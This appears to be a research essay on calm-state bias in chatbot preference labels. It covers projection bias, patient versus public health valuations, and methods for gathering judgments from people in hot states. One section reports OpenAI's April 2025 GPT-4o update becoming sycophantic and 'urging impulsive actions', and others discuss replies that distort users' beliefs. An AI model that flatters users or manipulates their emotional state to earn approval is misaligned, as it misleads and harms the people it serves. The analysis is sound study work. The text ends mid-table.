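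A calm person can also take more into account, because their attention isn't narrowed in the way Loewenstein described. They can think about next week, other people and the downsides of relief. This is a good reason to prefer calm judgments about a resignation letter or a loan, because the person will live with the result long after the feeling has passed. The reason is weaker when the calm person misjudges the most important consideration. A rater who weighs ten features of a reply but badly underestimates the user's pain could choose worse than someone who thinks only about the pain.

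Finally, people often agree afterwards with what they preferred when calm. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, note that people in the heat of the moment often do things they had not intended and soon regret. People looking back have seen the consequences, which they had not seen when they were planning or in the hot state. But they no longer feel what they felt in the hot state, and may not remember it well.

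Suppose someone decides on Monday to refuse a sedative during Tuesday's brain scan, then begs for it in the scanner. On Wednesday, they say Monday's decision was right. Wednesday's judgment isn't neutral, because the person is out of the scanner and calm, as they were on Monday. Bernheim and Rangel raise this objection to letting people choose in advance which of their choices should count. Someone choosing in advance is at a distance from the experience, so they cannot settle objectively whether distance improves decisions. Asking them which of those judgments to trust only adds another level of choice, and there is no natural place to stop. Their argument concerns choices made in advance, but it also applies to judgments made afterward, such as Wednesday's.

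Bernheim and Rangel do derive a result that favours the early view. They consider a person who gives extra weight to immediate rewards and count only decisions that commit the person to a whole plan at once. The best plan is then the one this person would commit to at the start, because nobody can choose their own past, and so no choice shows what a later self would have wanted earlier. This result gives little support to a calm rater, since it favours the early self only because evidence about the later selves is missing.

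### What calm people can miss

A person in a hot state can learn how much something matters. Bernheim and Rangel mention the view that people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and think about it too abstractly from a distance. Pain is probably the clearest example, since a description of it leaves out much of what makes it bad.

People in severe pain do not always choose relief. Loewenstein and Ubel cite Sigmund Freud, who refused anything stronger than aspirin while in severe pain because he preferred thinking in torment to being unable to think clearly. His refusal is better evidence of what he valued than the same choice would be from a healthy patient before an operation, because Freud was already feeling the pain when he chose.

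Calm people can also give too much weight to whatever is in front of them. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) call this the focusing illusion in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*. They argue that it and the tendency to underestimate how far people adapt cause systematic errors in predictions of how people will feel. A healthy person asked to rate life on dialysis thinks about dialysis, while a patient also spends the day thinking about work, family and meals. Similarly, a rater comparing two replies to a panicked message may focus on which one is more complete, because that is the easiest difference to see on a screen.

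### When a choice is a mistake

*Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2004) gives a detailed argument for overruling some choices. It starts from three premises: drug use among addicts is often a mistake, past use makes a person more sensitive to cues that trigger such mistakes, and addicts understand this weakness and try to manage it. In the model, a cue such as the sight of a needle can put a person into a hot mode, in which they take the drug whatever their preferences. In the cold mode, they consider all their options and how each affects their chance of entering the hot mode later.

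The argument relies on the hot mode being faulty, not on its being emotional. According to an earlier draft, *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain* (2002), cues give the brain an incomplete picture of the decision and leave the underlying preferences unchanged. Bernheim and Rangel later trace the fault to the brain system that learns which cues predict rewards. Repeated drug use makes this system malfunction when those cues appear. Without evidence of such a fault, a strong desire is no reason to overrule someone. In *From neuroscience to public policy* (2005), they hold that taking addictive substances is sometimes a mistake of this kind and sometimes rational.

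Their 2008 framework is more cautious. Roughly, option A counts as better for a person than option B only if the person never chooses B when both are available. Someone who picks the full page on panic attacks when calm and the short reply when panicking has not ranked the two. An analyst can either accept that ambiguity or find a reason to exclude one of the choices.

For Bernheim and Rangel, a good reason to disregard a choice is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. This doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car. By this definition, a choice is a mistake if the person made it under suspect conditions and chooses differently under better ones.

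This test is hard to apply to hot states. The aroused students at Berkeley answered factual questions about pregnancy and disease almost as they did when calm, so they had not forgotten the risks. They might still have failed to think of those risks while answering the other questions, which would count as a mistake. Or they might have thought of them and cared less, in which case the framework gives no reason to prefer their calm answers.

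Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as part of the situation that makes a snack more or less valuable, unlike the order of items on a menu, which should not matter. On this view, a sandwich for a hungry person and a sandwich for a full one are different goods, so someone can consistently want one at noon and refuse one at two o'clock. The choices conflict only when the person chooses differently for the same future meal, as the office workers in Amsterdam did.

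Bernheim and Rangel's most useful suggestion for calm-state bias concerns anxiety attacks. Suppose an attack is very unpleasant and also leaves someone unable to decide properly, so an analyst needs a substitute for their choice. They think the analyst should predict what someone with the same abnormal feelings would choose if their decision-making worked properly, and that it would be wrong to use the choice of a person who feels normal. For the person with numb hands and a racing heart, the target would be what they would want if they still felt the panic but could think clearly about the replies. A calm rater can think clearly but doesn't feel the panic, so their own preference may be wrong for this purpose.

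The painkiller example shows why it is hard to tell from choices alone who is mistaken. Suppose a strong painkiller brings relief but leaves the person groggy the next day. The relief is worth 10 to them when they are in pain, but when calm they expect it to be worth 6.8 (the numbers are again invented). They judge correctly how bad the grogginess will be when calm, but count only half of it when in pain. The informed choice uses the true values of both the relief and the grogginess.

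| True cost of the grogginess | Choice when calm | Choice in pain | Informed choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | take it | take it | take it |
| 8 | refuse | take it | take it |
| 15 | refuse | take it | refuse |
| 25 | refuse | refuse | refuse |

The calm choice is wrong when the harm from grogginess is between 6.8 and 10, and the choice made in pain is wrong when it is between 10 and 20. In both ranges, the calm person refuses and the person in pain accepts, so a dataset of their choices would look the same. A developer would need separate evidence about how far each person misjudges the relief and the grogginess.

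### Patients and the public

Health economists have faced a similar choice for decades. To decide which treatments to pay for, a health service needs to know how bad different conditions are, and it can ask either people who have them or the general public. Loewenstein and Ubel wrote in 2008 that British decisions about new drugs relied partly on the public's answers. People said how much money or time they would give up to be rid of a condition most of them had never had.

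Patients with long-term illnesses fairly consistently rate their lives higher than healthy people expect. For dialysis, the patients' figure was 0.56 and the public's was 0.39, where 1 is perfect health. Using the patients' figure would make some treatments look more valuable and others less. A cure that restores perfect health gains 0.44 by the patients' figure, compared with 0.61 by the public's. But a treatment that keeps someone alive on dialysis for another year is worth more by the patients' figure.

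Patients' answers also depend on whether they are asked about their mood or about what they would give up for better health. Loewenstein and Ubel report that people with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body, had moods similar to those of people without one. When the researchers asked the colostomy patients to imagine having ten years to live, the median patient would have given up 18 months to have normal bowels again. Many dialysis patients would give up more than half of their remaining years for working kidneys, even though they report normal happiness.

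Economists distinguish decision utility, the value people reveal by their choices, from experience utility, the pleasure or pain they feel moment by moment. Dolan and Kahneman (2008), in *Interpretations of utility and their implications for the valuation of health*, point out that the usual methods for valuing health rest on decision utility. The colostomy patients would look badly off by decision utility but fairly well off by experience utility.

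Several tests make it less likely that patients are exaggerating how happy they are. Loewenstein and Ubel telephoned people with Parkinson's disease and told half of them that the call came from their clinic. The other half thought researchers were surveying people in the area. Both groups reported the same satisfaction with their lives. In another study, dialysis patients and healthy people reported their mood when a handheld computer beeped at random times over a week. The two groups' moods differed only slightly.

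The researchers tested whether patients use the scale differently, so that a 70 means something else after years of illness. They had people with diabetes or emphysema, and people without either, rate 26 other circumstances, including dandruff, a long commute and quadriplegia. The two groups used the scale in the same way. The patients still ranked their own condition as less severe relative to the other circumstances than healthy people did.

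Correcting the public's mistake about happiness did not remove people's strong wish to avoid disability. In another experiment, participants recalled good and bad events from their own lives and considered how their feelings had changed over time. Afterwards, they expected a better quality of life with paraplegia or an amputated leg. But in a follow-up study, the same exercise had no significant effect on how much life participants would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to be free of a disability.

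Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that people care about more than how they feel, including what they can do and the meaning of their lives. They also found that three-quarters of respondents would trade some healthy life for better end-of-life care. For a specific improvement lasting only one month, such as less pain, the median trade was more than seven months of healthy life, and a record of moods would not explain why that month mattered so much.

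Bernheim argues that measuring well-being directly has serious conceptual problems, and prefers to define welfare by what people choose. Loewenstein and Ubel reply, in effect, that choices can rest on wrong predictions. They recommend combining choices with measures of well-being in a way that depends on the context. Their recommendation counts against treating either a user's mood or a rater's choice as the whole target, though it gives developers no formula for combining the two.

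The comparison with calm-state bias is imperfect because a patient who has been on dialysis for years may be as calm as anyone in the general public. The health studies show that experience of a condition matters, but not that people should judge it while in distress. Acute pain may also be different, since someone with a kidney stone has had no time to adapt.

### Labour pain

Christensen-Szalanski (1984), in *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values*, studied women's preferences about anaesthesia before and during labour, either of which could reasonably guide the decision. Before labour, a woman can think about the birth she wants, the risks of anaesthesia and her reasons for avoiding it, while during labour she knows how much it hurts. Most of the benefit of anaesthesia comes within hours, while she is still in pain, so her judgment during labour is unusually well informed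 about the pain, which matters most to the choice.

The reversal could still have either cause. Some women may have learned that the pain was worse than they expected, while others may have stopped thinking about reasons that still mattered to them. Asking a woman in labour whether she remembers why she wanted to avoid anaesthesia would help to tell these cases apart. If she can explain her reasons and still asks for anaesthesia, her request is hard to dismiss as narrowed attention.

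Her opinion a month later is less decisive than it seems, because she is again judging from outside the pain. It counts for more if she is glad she had the anaesthetic than if she would rather have gone without it, because she is then disagreeing with a refusal she also made while calm.

A chatbot that helps a pregnant woman write a birth plan could ask what should happen if the pain is worse than she expects. It does not have to choose in advance between what she wants now and what she may want during labor. Her answer would still be a prediction made while calm, but she would at least have considered that she might change her mind.

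### An angry message

Someone who has just argued with their sister asks a chatbot for help with a message and prefers the harsher of two drafts. Their anger may reflect something that a stranger would miss. If the sister has broken the same promise three times, a polite draft that treats the latest time as a misunderstanding would be wrong, but a calm rater who likes good manners might still choose it.

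The calm view deserves more weight in deciding whether to send an insult. The satisfaction will probably be over by the evening, while the sister may remember the words for years. The choice also affects her, but she has no say in the label. Lerner and colleagues review studies in which angry people saw less risk and relied more on shortcuts, which is another reason for caution.

The two judgments may concern different parts of the draft. The user's anger is better evidence about how serious the complaint is than about which words will get the sister to listen. A reply could state the broken promises bluntly and leave out the insult. A rater who can only choose between a harsh draft and a soft one has no way to ask for this.

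### A craving

The case for overruling the hot judgment is strongest for a craving, because there is independent evidence that cravings can mislead. Berridge and Aldridge argue that a cue can trigger a craving by changing decision utility alone. A person can then want a cigarette much more without any change in how good it will feel, so the strength of the craving is poor evidence of how much they would enjoy smoking.

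A smoker's craving is better evidence of how hard it is to resist smoking than of whether they should smoke. A rater who has never smoked might choose a reply that tells the user to hold out and think of their health, without realising how little that helps at midnight outside a shop. The user's judgment could improve the advice on getting through the next half hour, even if the developer gives no weight to their wish to smoke.

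Many people who struggle with addiction also make their own rules in advance. Suppose a user asks a chatbot in the morning to talk them out of smoking if they come back that night. A chatbot that follows this calm request respects a choice the user made about that situation. Without such a request, a developer who assumes that every smoker secretly wants to quit is imposing their own aim, since Bernheim and Rangel allow that some use of addictive substances is rational.

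### A definition of cruelty

A company that forbids its model to help with cruel treatment has to decide what counts as cruel. The people who write the definition are probably warm, fed and free of serious pain. Suppose they decide that keeping a prisoner in a cold cell is merely uncomfortable. In the ice-water experiment, people were more likely to call the use of cold torture while they had an arm in the water, which suggests that the writers could be underestimating the suffering. Reflection would not necessarily correct this, since they could reread the definition every day for a month and endorse it each time while still underestimating how much the cold hurts.

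Someone in agony would not be the ideal author of a definition either. They might call a painful but necessary operation cruel, and a definition also has to deal with consent, intention and purpose. Answering these questions requires comparing many cases, which is easier when calm. Calm people could draft the definition but give those who have gone through each treatment real authority over how severe it is. Those people would rely on memory, which may understate the pain, but they would know more than someone who has never experienced it.

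The definition differs from the craving because pain is direct evidence of how much a treatment hurts, while a craving is only weak evidence of how good the drug will be. A definition also applies to everyone the model deals with, so if a few comfortable writers misjudge it, the mistake could affect far more people than one user's angry message.

### Which part of the skew is intended

A developer that wants to train on reflective preferences has reason to welcome some of the skew. When calm raters score down a reply that encourages a smoker to light up, or one that adds insults to an angry user's message, they may be expressing the preferences the developer wants. If so, adding more labels from people who are craving a cigarette or angry would move the reward model away from the target.

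The same developer has no reason to want errors that come from misunderstanding the hot state. In the painkiller example, refusing when the harm from grogginess is 15 is the intended result, but refusing when it is 8 is a mistake even by the standard of informed reflection. Calm raters refuse in both cases, and the reward model learns from both refusals.

What people want while calm can also differ from what they want, on reflection, for times when they are not calm. Someone who is calm and curious about panic attacks may like a full page on the subject, but might also decide that during an attack they want three lines and a question about chest pain, with the full page available later. A rater who picks the reply they would enjoy reading at their desk records what they want while calm, which may not be what they would choose, on reflection, for a panic attack.

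Whether a particular skew is intended also depends on what the developer decided beforehand. A company that finds its reward model favours calm judgments could defend the skew by pointing to a published commitment to long-term interests. This defence would be weak if nobody had checked which hot-state wishes users would later stand by. The commitment covers the smoker who is later glad that the chatbot did not encourage them, but not the person with a kidney stone who still thinks, a week later, that the chatbot should have told them to get pain relief at once.

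## What happens when judgments are collected in hot states

Chatbot companies collect some judgments from people in hot states, because users can rate a reply while they are frightened, angry or in pain. Someone with numb hands and a racing heart is unlikely to open a rating task, but they might press a thumbs-up button. If calm raters misjudge what people in these states want, asking them directly seems the obvious correction.

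The evidence so far suggests that collecting judgments in hot states can replace one error with another. Users often approve of replies that are too quick to agree with them, and algorithms that learn from people's immediate reactions tend to promote angry material. Researchers could collect hot-state judgments more carefully, but each method of doing so has problems.

### Ratings from users in distress

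Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had language models read the conversations. One model filtered out the purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales, including how vulnerable the user seemed. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis or an immediate threat to the user's safety. Anthropic puts moderate vulnerability, which includes acute distress and major upheavals, at about one conversation in 55.

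Vulnerability overlaps only partly with hot states. Someone who has lost their job and has nobody to talk to may be vulnerable for months and still be calm when they write, while a customer who is furious about a late parcel is in a hot state but not especially vulnerable. The screening model's instructions listed panic attacks as a sign of moderate vulnerability, so the share of users in acute fear could be well above one in 300. It could also be lower, since many vulnerable users are not in acute fear.

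Sharma and colleagues also studied 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Of these ratings, 79.8% were positive. The researchers looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that they could distort what users believed, valued or did. For example, the chatbot might confirm that the government is following someone, declare a user's partner toxic, or write every word of a breakup message.

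When the potential for distortion was moderate or severe, users gave a thumbs-up more often than the overall rate, whether the distortion involved beliefs, values or actions. The pattern was consistent across topics, so it doesn't arise merely because people rate personal conversations more generously than coding ones. In the unrated conversations, the potential for distortion was more common when users were more vulnerable.

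This doesn't prove that the people who pressed thumbs-up were in a hot state. The button doesn't record emotion, and a user may press it an hour later or while calmly enjoying flattery. Each rating also applies to a whole conversation, and the user never saw a different reply. A panicking user might approve of the full page on panic attacks because any answer was a relief, even if they would have preferred the short reply.

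People who rate conversations may also differ from other users. Anthropic expects them to rate the conversations that stand out, so the sample probably contains too many very good and very bad ones.

### Ratings after users have acted

Some rated conversations contained signs that the distortion had already happened. For example, a user might report sending a message that Claude had drafted and then write "it wasn't me". Positive ratings were well below the overall rate in conversations with signs of distorted actions or value judgments, but above it when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs.

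The ratings are not enough to show that people approve of such replies in a hot state and regret them once they are calm. The researchers used expressions of regret as one of the signs of distortion, so low ratings are partly built into the category. They also compared different conversations, not the same person's ratings before and after. Users who sent a message and were happy with it might leave no sign of distortion, and those who regretted it may never have come back to say so.

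The result for beliefs points to a limit of delayed ratings. A user who sends their sister a cruel message can see that something went wrong when she stops replying. But a user who still believes that their neighbours are spying on them hasn't noticed a mistake, so they may give another thumbs-up when asked again a week later.

Approving a "disempowering" reply isn't always a mistake either. Sharma and colleagues tested how an Anthropic reward model scored such replies. In one of their invented conversations, a user hadn't eaten by one in the afternoon, had a report due at five, and asked the chatbot to decide for them because they couldn't think straight. One reply told them to stop, eat whatever was quickest, then work for 45 minutes. The other gave similar advice but left the decision to them and asked what sounded more doable.

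The researchers' grading model classed the first reply as disempowering, but the reward model scored it 0.84 and the second reply −0.14. The higher score seems reasonable, because the user was hungry and tired and had said they wanted a decision. A calm person who values independence might prefer the second reply and underestimate how hard even a small choice can be in that state. Some replies that users reward in hot states may therefore be good help that is wrongly classed as disempowering by a calm standard.

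The reward model did not consistently favour disempowering replies. The researchers generated 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite such replies, then picked the highest-scoring reply from increasingly large subsets. The share of disempowering replies among those picked did not change substantially as the subsets grew. This suggests that Anthropic's training had not simply copied the pattern in the thumbs-up data, though the researchers acknowledge that their grading model was noisy and their prompts were not typical of real use.

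### OpenAI's April 2025 update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a clear example of user ratings contributing to a failure. The company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and also ended up "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". For example, it could have readily helped a user who wanted to send their sister an insult.

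OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But according to the company's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

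As an example with invented numbers, suppose the main signal scores a frank reply 1 point above an agreeable one, while the signal from user ratings scores the agreeable reply 2 points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the frank reply wins by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. If the main signal's weight falls to 60% and the scores stay the same, the agreeable reply wins by 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points, and the model learns to agree.

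OpenAI also relied on users' approval to decide whether to release the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. Since the same kind of feedback had helped train the model, the user test was unlikely to reveal a flaw that users enjoyed. None of OpenAI's release tests specifically measured sycophancy.

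In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". That describes when people gave the feedback, and OpenAI published no data on how they felt. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the company could not say how much of the problem came from the ratings. Cheerful users who enjoy praise may have contributed more than angry or frightened ones. The episode is therefore weak evidence about judgments made in hot states, though it strongly supports the claim that training on immediate approval can go wrong.

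### Engagement on social media

Social media companies have been learning from immediate reactions for much longer. Their algorithms usually predict whether someone will reply to a post, share it or linger on it, and rank posts accordingly. Such data could be skewed in the opposite direction from calm-state bias, giving too much weight to moments when something provoked the user.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers gathered the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order. The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the latest tweets, in standard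 deviations.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The political tweets the algorithm picked were much angrier than the ones people would have seen without it, and people wanted them less. Yet Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm. A company that judged the algorithm by time spent would have concluded that users preferred it.

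This study is only indirect evidence about hot and calm states. Participants said whether they wanted more tweets like the one they had just read, when any anger it caused was probably still fresh. The study therefore compares two ways of recording a preference more than two emotional states. An angry person can still say, if asked, that they would rather not be made angry. For chatbots, this suggests that the wording of the question may matter as much as the user's state. Asking "Would you want a reply like this the next time you panic?" might get a different answer than a thumbs-up button would.

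Milli and colleagues simulated a third feed from the ten tweets that each participant had said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger and more happiness than the algorithm's feed. It was also less hostile, but mainly because it left out attacks on the reader's own political side; attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a larger selection might have given a better result.

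A newer study suggests that some immediate reactions are better evidence than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected the feeds of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in late 2024. They compared the ranking of values expressed in posts, such as caring or tradition, with the ranking of values that users said they held, where a correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match.

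Posts from accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with a correlation of 0.30. Among these posts, the ones the algorithm favoured had a correlation of −0.15, so it tended to promote values that users ranked lower. The posts people liked or shared matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies matched much less well, with correlations of −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans.

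Epstein and colleagues suggest that people often reply to posts they object to, and that X's algorithm then shows them more such posts. Replies made up 6.8% of the reactions, but the algorithm may give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If each reply counted 27 times and every other reaction once, replies would supply about two thirds of the total weight.

The explanation is plausible but unproven. The reaction data cover only 961 events from 149 people, and the researchers did not test whether replies cause the mismatch. In a second study, the algorithm slightly favoured Republicans' values but still worked against Democrats'.

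A chatbot company could make a similar mistake if it trained its system to prolong conversations. A user who is angry with the chatbot may send twenty messages, while one who got the right answer straight away sends one, so the system could learn to provoke people. Training on thumbs-up ratings has a related problem, since the system could learn to please people.

### Prompts triggered by real events

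Researchers could recruit volunteers in advance and ask them for a judgment when a real event occurs. For example, someone who has frequent panic attacks could agree to let a chatbot show them two short replies whenever they report that an attack is starting. They would tap the one they preferred, and the researchers would store the choice with the time and the reported level of fear. Someone giving up smoking could do the same during a craving.

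The main advantage is that the emotion is integral, so the volunteer's choice can reflect things a calm rater would have to imagine, such as how hard it is to read a list with shaking hands. No other method comes as close to a real user's situation.

The main weakness of collecting judgments in hot states is that people in the worst states are the least likely to answer. Suppose researchers send 1,000 prompts, of which 200 reach people in a hot state. If 60% of the calm people answer but only 15% of those in a hot state do, the researchers receive 480 calm judgments and 30 hot ones. Hot-state judgments then make up about 6% of the data instead of 20%.

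Automatic triggers would reach people who don't report an attack, but they can be wrong. A watch that sends a prompt whenever someone's heart speeds up will also send one when they climb stairs. Software that looks for panic in messages will miss a frightened person who writes calmly.

The prompt may also change the volunteer's state. Rating their fear from 0 to 10 turns their attention from the symptoms to the question, which may calm them slightly. If they see the breathing advice before they choose, it may have begun to work. The researchers would then record the judgment of someone who is recovering.

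Projection bias and narrowed attention can lead people in hot states to overvalue immediate relief, so even a judgment made at the height of an attack would not establish which reply is better overall.

Researchers could reduce this problem by asking narrower questions. The person is well placed to answer "Could you follow this?" and "Did this make the fear worse?" To answer "Which reply is better?", they must also judge the accuracy of the medical advice and its later consequences, which a calm doctor could judge better. Researchers would still have to decide how much each answer should count when combining them.

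### Inducing emotion in the laboratory

Researchers can also bring calm volunteers into a laboratory and put a random half of them into a hot state. Both groups then judge the same pairs of replies. Because assignment is random, a consistent difference between the groups' judgments is good evidence that the procedure caused it. Thumbs-up ratings and prompts during real events cannot separate the effect of a state as cleanly from the traits of people who tend to be in it.

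The easiest way to put raters in a hot state is to show them a frightening or sad film clip. This is cheap and works for many people at once, but the resulting emotion is usually incidental, meaning unrelated to what they are judging. It may barely change the labels, just as incidental disgust seems to barely change moral judgments. The feeling may also fade after a few comparisons, so later labels would come from raters who had calmed down.

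Volunteers who hold a hand or arm in ice water while judging replies to someone in pain feel real pain themselves, which is at least similar to the user's. However, most people can't keep their arm in the water for long, so a volunteer may prefer a shorter reply because it lets them take their arm out sooner. A real patient may prefer the same reply because they can take in only a few words. The label would be the same, but only the patient's reason would apply to other users.

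Researchers can separate these reasons by fixing how long the arm stays in the water, whichever reply the volunteer chooses. They could also read both replies aloud for the same length of time and vary only the advice. This would make the result easier to interpret, but the experiment would be less like using a chatbot.

The threat of a mild electric shock can keep a volunteer afraid for much of a session, because they don't know when the shock will come. But the fear is about the shock, and the volunteer knows that the researchers will not seriously hurt them. A person having a panic attack may believe they are about to die, and no responsible experiment could convince someone of that.

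All of these procedures give participants strong clues about what the researchers expect. Someone who watches a frightening film and then chooses between a reassuring reply and a frank one can easily guess the purpose. They may pick the reassuring reply to help the researchers, or because they think frightened people are supposed to want it. Researchers could test how serious this problem is by having a third group watch a neutral film, read a description of the frightening one and answer as they think its viewers would. If their answers matched those of the frightened group, the experiment would have shown very little about how fear affects people's choices.

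The volunteers are also unusual, since people who agree to hold an arm in ice water probably fear pain less than those who refuse. A careful researcher would exclude people with heart disease or a panic disorder, but their judgments are among those missing from the data.

### Immersive simulation

Researchers can use a virtual reality headset to make the emotion relevant to the request for help. A volunteer could stand in a simulated kitchen while a pan catches fire, ask an assistant what to do, and choose between two sets of instructions. Their fear would be about the fire, as a real user's would be, and the researchers could repeat the same fire with a hundred people.

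Researchers can also use a simulation to measure whether the preferred reply worked. They could record how long each person took to cover the pan and whether they tried to put the fire out with water, which would make an oil fire worse. If frightened volunteers preferred a three-word instruction but made more mistakes with it, their preference would be a poor guide to what helps. Few other methods check this so directly, but the check works only when people agree on what counts as success.

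One weakness of simulating a fire is that the volunteer knows it can't burn them. Simulations also stress some people more than others. In *Visceral Machines* (McDuff and Kapoor, 2018), four experienced drivers steered a simulated car through a maze. Two said the task was stressful "a lot" and two said "a little". Combining labels from all four would have mixed quite different states, even though the situation was the same.

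Many hot states also can't be simulated well. A headset can imitate a fire or a great height, but it can't produce the pain of a kidney stone or a craving for nicotine. It could simulate a bereavement only by telling the volunteer a story, and the volunteer would then have to imagine the grief, much as calm raters already do.

### Physiological signals as a reward

The maze was part of an attempt to use the body's reactions directly as a training signal. McDuff and Kapoor clipped a sensor to each driver's index finger. When a person is startled or anxious, the body sends blood away from the fingers and towards the muscles and vital organs, so the pulse in the finger weakens. In one recording, the pulse weakened before the driver hit a wall. The signal can therefore indicate danger earlier than a penalty for crashing, and it is present even when the driver narrowly avoids a crash.

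Each person drove for about 20 minutes, and the four recordings together contained 101,734 video frames. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the strength of the pulse, on a scale from 0 to 1, from what the driver could see. Narrow turns and nearby walls led to low predictions, meaning more stress. A second system then learned to drive the car, using this combined reward:

combined reward = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted pulse strength

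The number λ sets the balance between the two parts. When λ is 1, the car learns only from its task, such as keeping up its speed or reaching a goal. When λ is 0, it learns only to avoid scenes that would make the driver tense. In all three tasks McDuff and Kapoor tested, the car learned faster from a suitable mixture than from either part alone. They also report fewer collisions during training.

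This was an early demonstration that a machine can learn something useful from an involuntary reaction. It worked partly because the pulse gave constant feedback. In the task with a goal, the car otherwise received a reward only when it arrived and a penalty only when it crashed. But the evidence comes from four people and one maze. The researchers tested the network's predictions on later parts of the same recordings, which does not show that it would work for other drivers or on other roads.

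McDuff and Kapoor describe a related study from the same period in which researchers used people's smiles to train a system that generates sketches. Its later sketches produced significantly more positive facial expressions.

Body sensors are appealing for chatbots because they can record a user's reaction without asking them to press a button or answer a question. If someone is in too much pain to compare two replies, sensors might still detect whether a reply made them more or less tense. They could also reveal when a calm-sounding message comes from a frightened person.

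A person's pulse does not directly measure their preferences. McDuff and Kapoor assumed that less stress is better, which makes sense for driving because stress often means that a crash is near. In a conversation, the reply that lowers stress may be the wrong one. If a person with a racing heart also has chest pain, an instruction to call an ambulance could frighten them more than a promise that everything is fine. A chatbot rewarded for keeping the person's pulse steady would learn to make the promise.

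The signal also doesn't show why a person reacted. Excitement and fear can both make the heart race, and a user may become tense because a reply is wrong, because it is correct but blunt, or because the phone rang. Researchers would have to work out which part of the reply caused the change, if any did. A system trained on this signal would learn how to alter people's states rather than what people want while in them.

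### Language models in the role of a distressed person

A developer can avoid putting anyone in distress by having a language model play the user. The model receives a description, such as "you are having a panic attack and can hardly read", and chooses between replies. It can do this millions of times, and the developer can change one detail at a time to see whether the choice changes.

Sharma and colleagues used a similar method to create the prompts for their reward model test. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations, telling it to include typos and informal language and sometimes to give the user a vulnerability, such as a panic disorder, suicidal thoughts, a recent loss or severe isolation. A different model then wrote replies under instructions that encouraged disempowering behaviour, and the researchers kept the 360 conversations that most often led to disempowering replies.

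This is a good way to find weaknesses before real users encounter them. It can show that a reward model prefers a risky reply when the user seems desperate, without involving anyone who is desperate. But the researchers selected conversations that led to bad replies, so the results can't show how often the problem arises in practice. Claude also wrote the messages, so they are a language model's imitation of how distressed people write.

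The problem is more serious when the model supplies the preference as well as the message. Such role-play easily becomes a caricature, as it did when a small model refused every gamble after being told that it was mildly afraid. If a model playing a panicked person always chooses the shortest reply, a developer might conclude that frightened people never want explanations. More role-play would not reveal the mistake, because every new label would come from the same stereotype, which the model may have learned from calm people's descriptions of panic.

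### Consent and harm

A person in a hot state is poorly placed to decide whether to take part in research. Someone who fears they are dying will probably agree to anything that seems to bring help sooner. A user in that state would also not think about the fact that pressing thumbs-up on Claude.ai sends Anthropic the full text of the conversation, without their name but including anything they wrote about the crisis.

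Researchers can ask for consent in advance, when the person is calm. This is better than asking during an attack, but the person has to predict how they will feel about being asked a question during one. If calm people underestimate the effects of hot states, some will agree to more than they can comfortably bear. Volunteers should therefore be able to stop with a single tap, and should still get any reply they need if they don't answer the question.

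The researchers could protect the volunteers further by showing them their answers the next day and deleting any they didn't want to share. But someone who is embarrassed by what they preferred while angry or craving a drug may remove the judgments that differed from their calm ones. The remaining data would contain only the hot-state judgments that people were willing to share once calm. That loss may be acceptable, but the researchers would have to report how many answers people withdrew.

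Safety also limits which replies researchers can compare. To learn which of two replies people in crisis prefer, they have to show each person both replies or show each reply to a different group. This is acceptable when both replies are safe and differ in length or tone. But it would be wrong to show a person with chest pain a reply that doesn't tell them to call an ambulance, even though their reaction would be informative. The most serious mistakes can therefore be studied only with invented users, simulations or records of past cases.

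Sharma and colleagues argue that in an acute crisis, a user's immediate safety should come before efforts to preserve their independence. Safety should also come before data collection. If asking the user to compare two replies delays a call for help by thirty seconds, the delay could harm them.

Deliberately causing distress needs a stronger justification than recording distress that already exists. A few minutes of cold water may be acceptable for a healthy adult who can stop at any time, but inducing severe panic, grief or drug withdrawal to obtain preference labels would not be. The states researchers may induce are therefore mostly mild, although the gap between calm and hot judgments is probably largest in severe ones.

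### Gains and distortions by method

For each method, the table lists what it could correct and the main distortion it could add. The entries are mostly inferences from other research, except those for thumbs-up ratings and engagement data, which companies already use. No known study has used event-triggered prompts, induced emotion or immersive simulation to collect preference labels for training a chatbot.

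| Method | Skew it could correct | Distortion it could add |
|---|---|---|
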